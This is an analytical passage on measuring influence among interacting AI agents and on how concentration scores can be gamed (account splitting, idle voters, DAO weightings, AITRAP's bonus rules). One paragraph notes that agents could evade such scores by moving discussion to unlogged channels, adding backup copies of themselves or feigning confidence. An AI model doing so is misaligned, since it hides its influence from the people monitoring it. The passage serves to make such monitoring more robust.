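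The ratio can be 1 even when one agent has influenced another. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions. On their own, the first says yes 80% of the time and the second 20%. After a discussion, the second adopts the first's view and also says yes 80% of the time. Its answers are as far from an even split as before, so the ratio is 1. Liu also defines a version that compares agents with one another, which would fall to 0 in this case. It would show that the agents had converged, but not which of them had moved.

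The ratio can also exceed 1 without any influence. In Liu's simulations, groups that worked with images had ratios of 1.36 to 1.43, which suggested strong coupling. When Liu switched off a module designed to alter image outputs and reran the simulations with the same random seeds, the ratios fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. With the module on, even agents that could not communicate had ratios of 1.48 to 1.55. For any surprising effect in a simulation, Liu recommends switching off whatever could produce it by design, keeping everything else fixed and measuring again.

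Tests with GPT-4o-mini gave a ratio of 1.02 for text and 1.72 for real images, and Liu interprets the second figure as coupling. But the baseline agents worked with text, so the images alone could have made the answers less evenly spread. Only a comparison with isolated agents given the same images would show whether communication contributed.

The ratio can therefore support a claim that outputs are more evenly spread in one condition than in another. It supports a claim about communication only if the conditions differ in communication alone, and it cannot identify an influential agent. Liu says that it also does not measure whether the content is harmful. Liu proposes trying to refute the measure by increasing communication between agents step by step and checking whether the ratio changes with it. The example of the two agents suggests that the measure would fail this test in some groups.

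### When the score becomes a target

If a platform promises to keep a concentration index low, or pays agents according to their influence scores, people have a reason to change the index or the scores without changing who makes the decisions.

Any index that counts accounts separately can reward voters for splitting their votes among several accounts. When pay depends on voting power, the choice of index affects how much large voters can gain. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several large voters splitting at once, with at least one whole vote per account. Their combined Shapley–Shubik index cannot exceed twice their share of the votes, but the normalised Banzhaf index has no such limit. Grouping accounts by their voting records removes the reward for simple splitting, but an owner could get around this by making the accounts disagree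 on proposals the owner doesn't care about.

Adding idle voters makes influence look less concentrated on any index based on voting weights. Suppose nine agents with one vote each join the committee of five but never vote, and proposals need a majority of the votes cast. The effective number rises from 3.5 to 10.1, although the same five agents still make every decision. A's absolute Banzhaf measure falls from 0.88 to 0.66 if the analyst assumes that the idle agents vote at random, but stays at 0.88 if she leaves them out.

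*Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) avoids this by multiplying each voter's weight by the number of proposals it voted on, so idle agents score zero. The study found that richer holders tended to vote more often in many of these organisations, so the formal weights understated the concentration of voting.

Fábrega and colleagues instead treat all indifferent voters as one bloc. The nine idle agents would form the committee's largest bloc, with half the weight, so adding them would make the committee look slightly more concentrated. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), an earlier paper on the same measure, shows that delegation can reduce concentration in such a group by breaking up the idle bloc. This is a real improvement only if the delegates are independent of one another.

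Using power indices creates an incentive to move decisions out of the vote, for example to a planner that has no vote but chooses the proposals. Using message counts creates a similar incentive to move discussion to channels the analyst does not log. Using leave-one-out effects creates an incentive to add a backup copy of a dominant agent. Using influence weights gives agents an incentive to sound certain when the others defer to confidence.

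On AITRAP, the four highest-scoring agents had 97.2% of the total activity score on 19 October. By 25 October, after changes to the taxes and rewards, they had 49.4%, though the top ten still had more than 92%. Lei and Lei do not attribute the fall in the top four's share to any one change, because the changes came within days of one another. The score includes taxes and bonuses, so new payment rules can change it even if the agents influence one another as before.

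AITRAP's rules also show how hard it is to prevent abuse. An agent could earn a 180-credit bonus for being the first to continue certain nodes, but not its own. This rule applied to seats rather than owners, so an owner with two seats could presumably use one to continue the other's nodes. The rule also discouraged the collaboration that the bonus was meant to encourage, because if an agent continued its own node first, nobody could then earn the bonus on that node.

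A platform that sets a target for concentration should pair it with a test that is harder to game. For example, it could withhold all contributions from one owner's agents in a random sample of decisions and measure how often the outcome changes. Splitting accounts or adding idle voters would not affect this test, and the test would also count the influence of a planner that has no vote.
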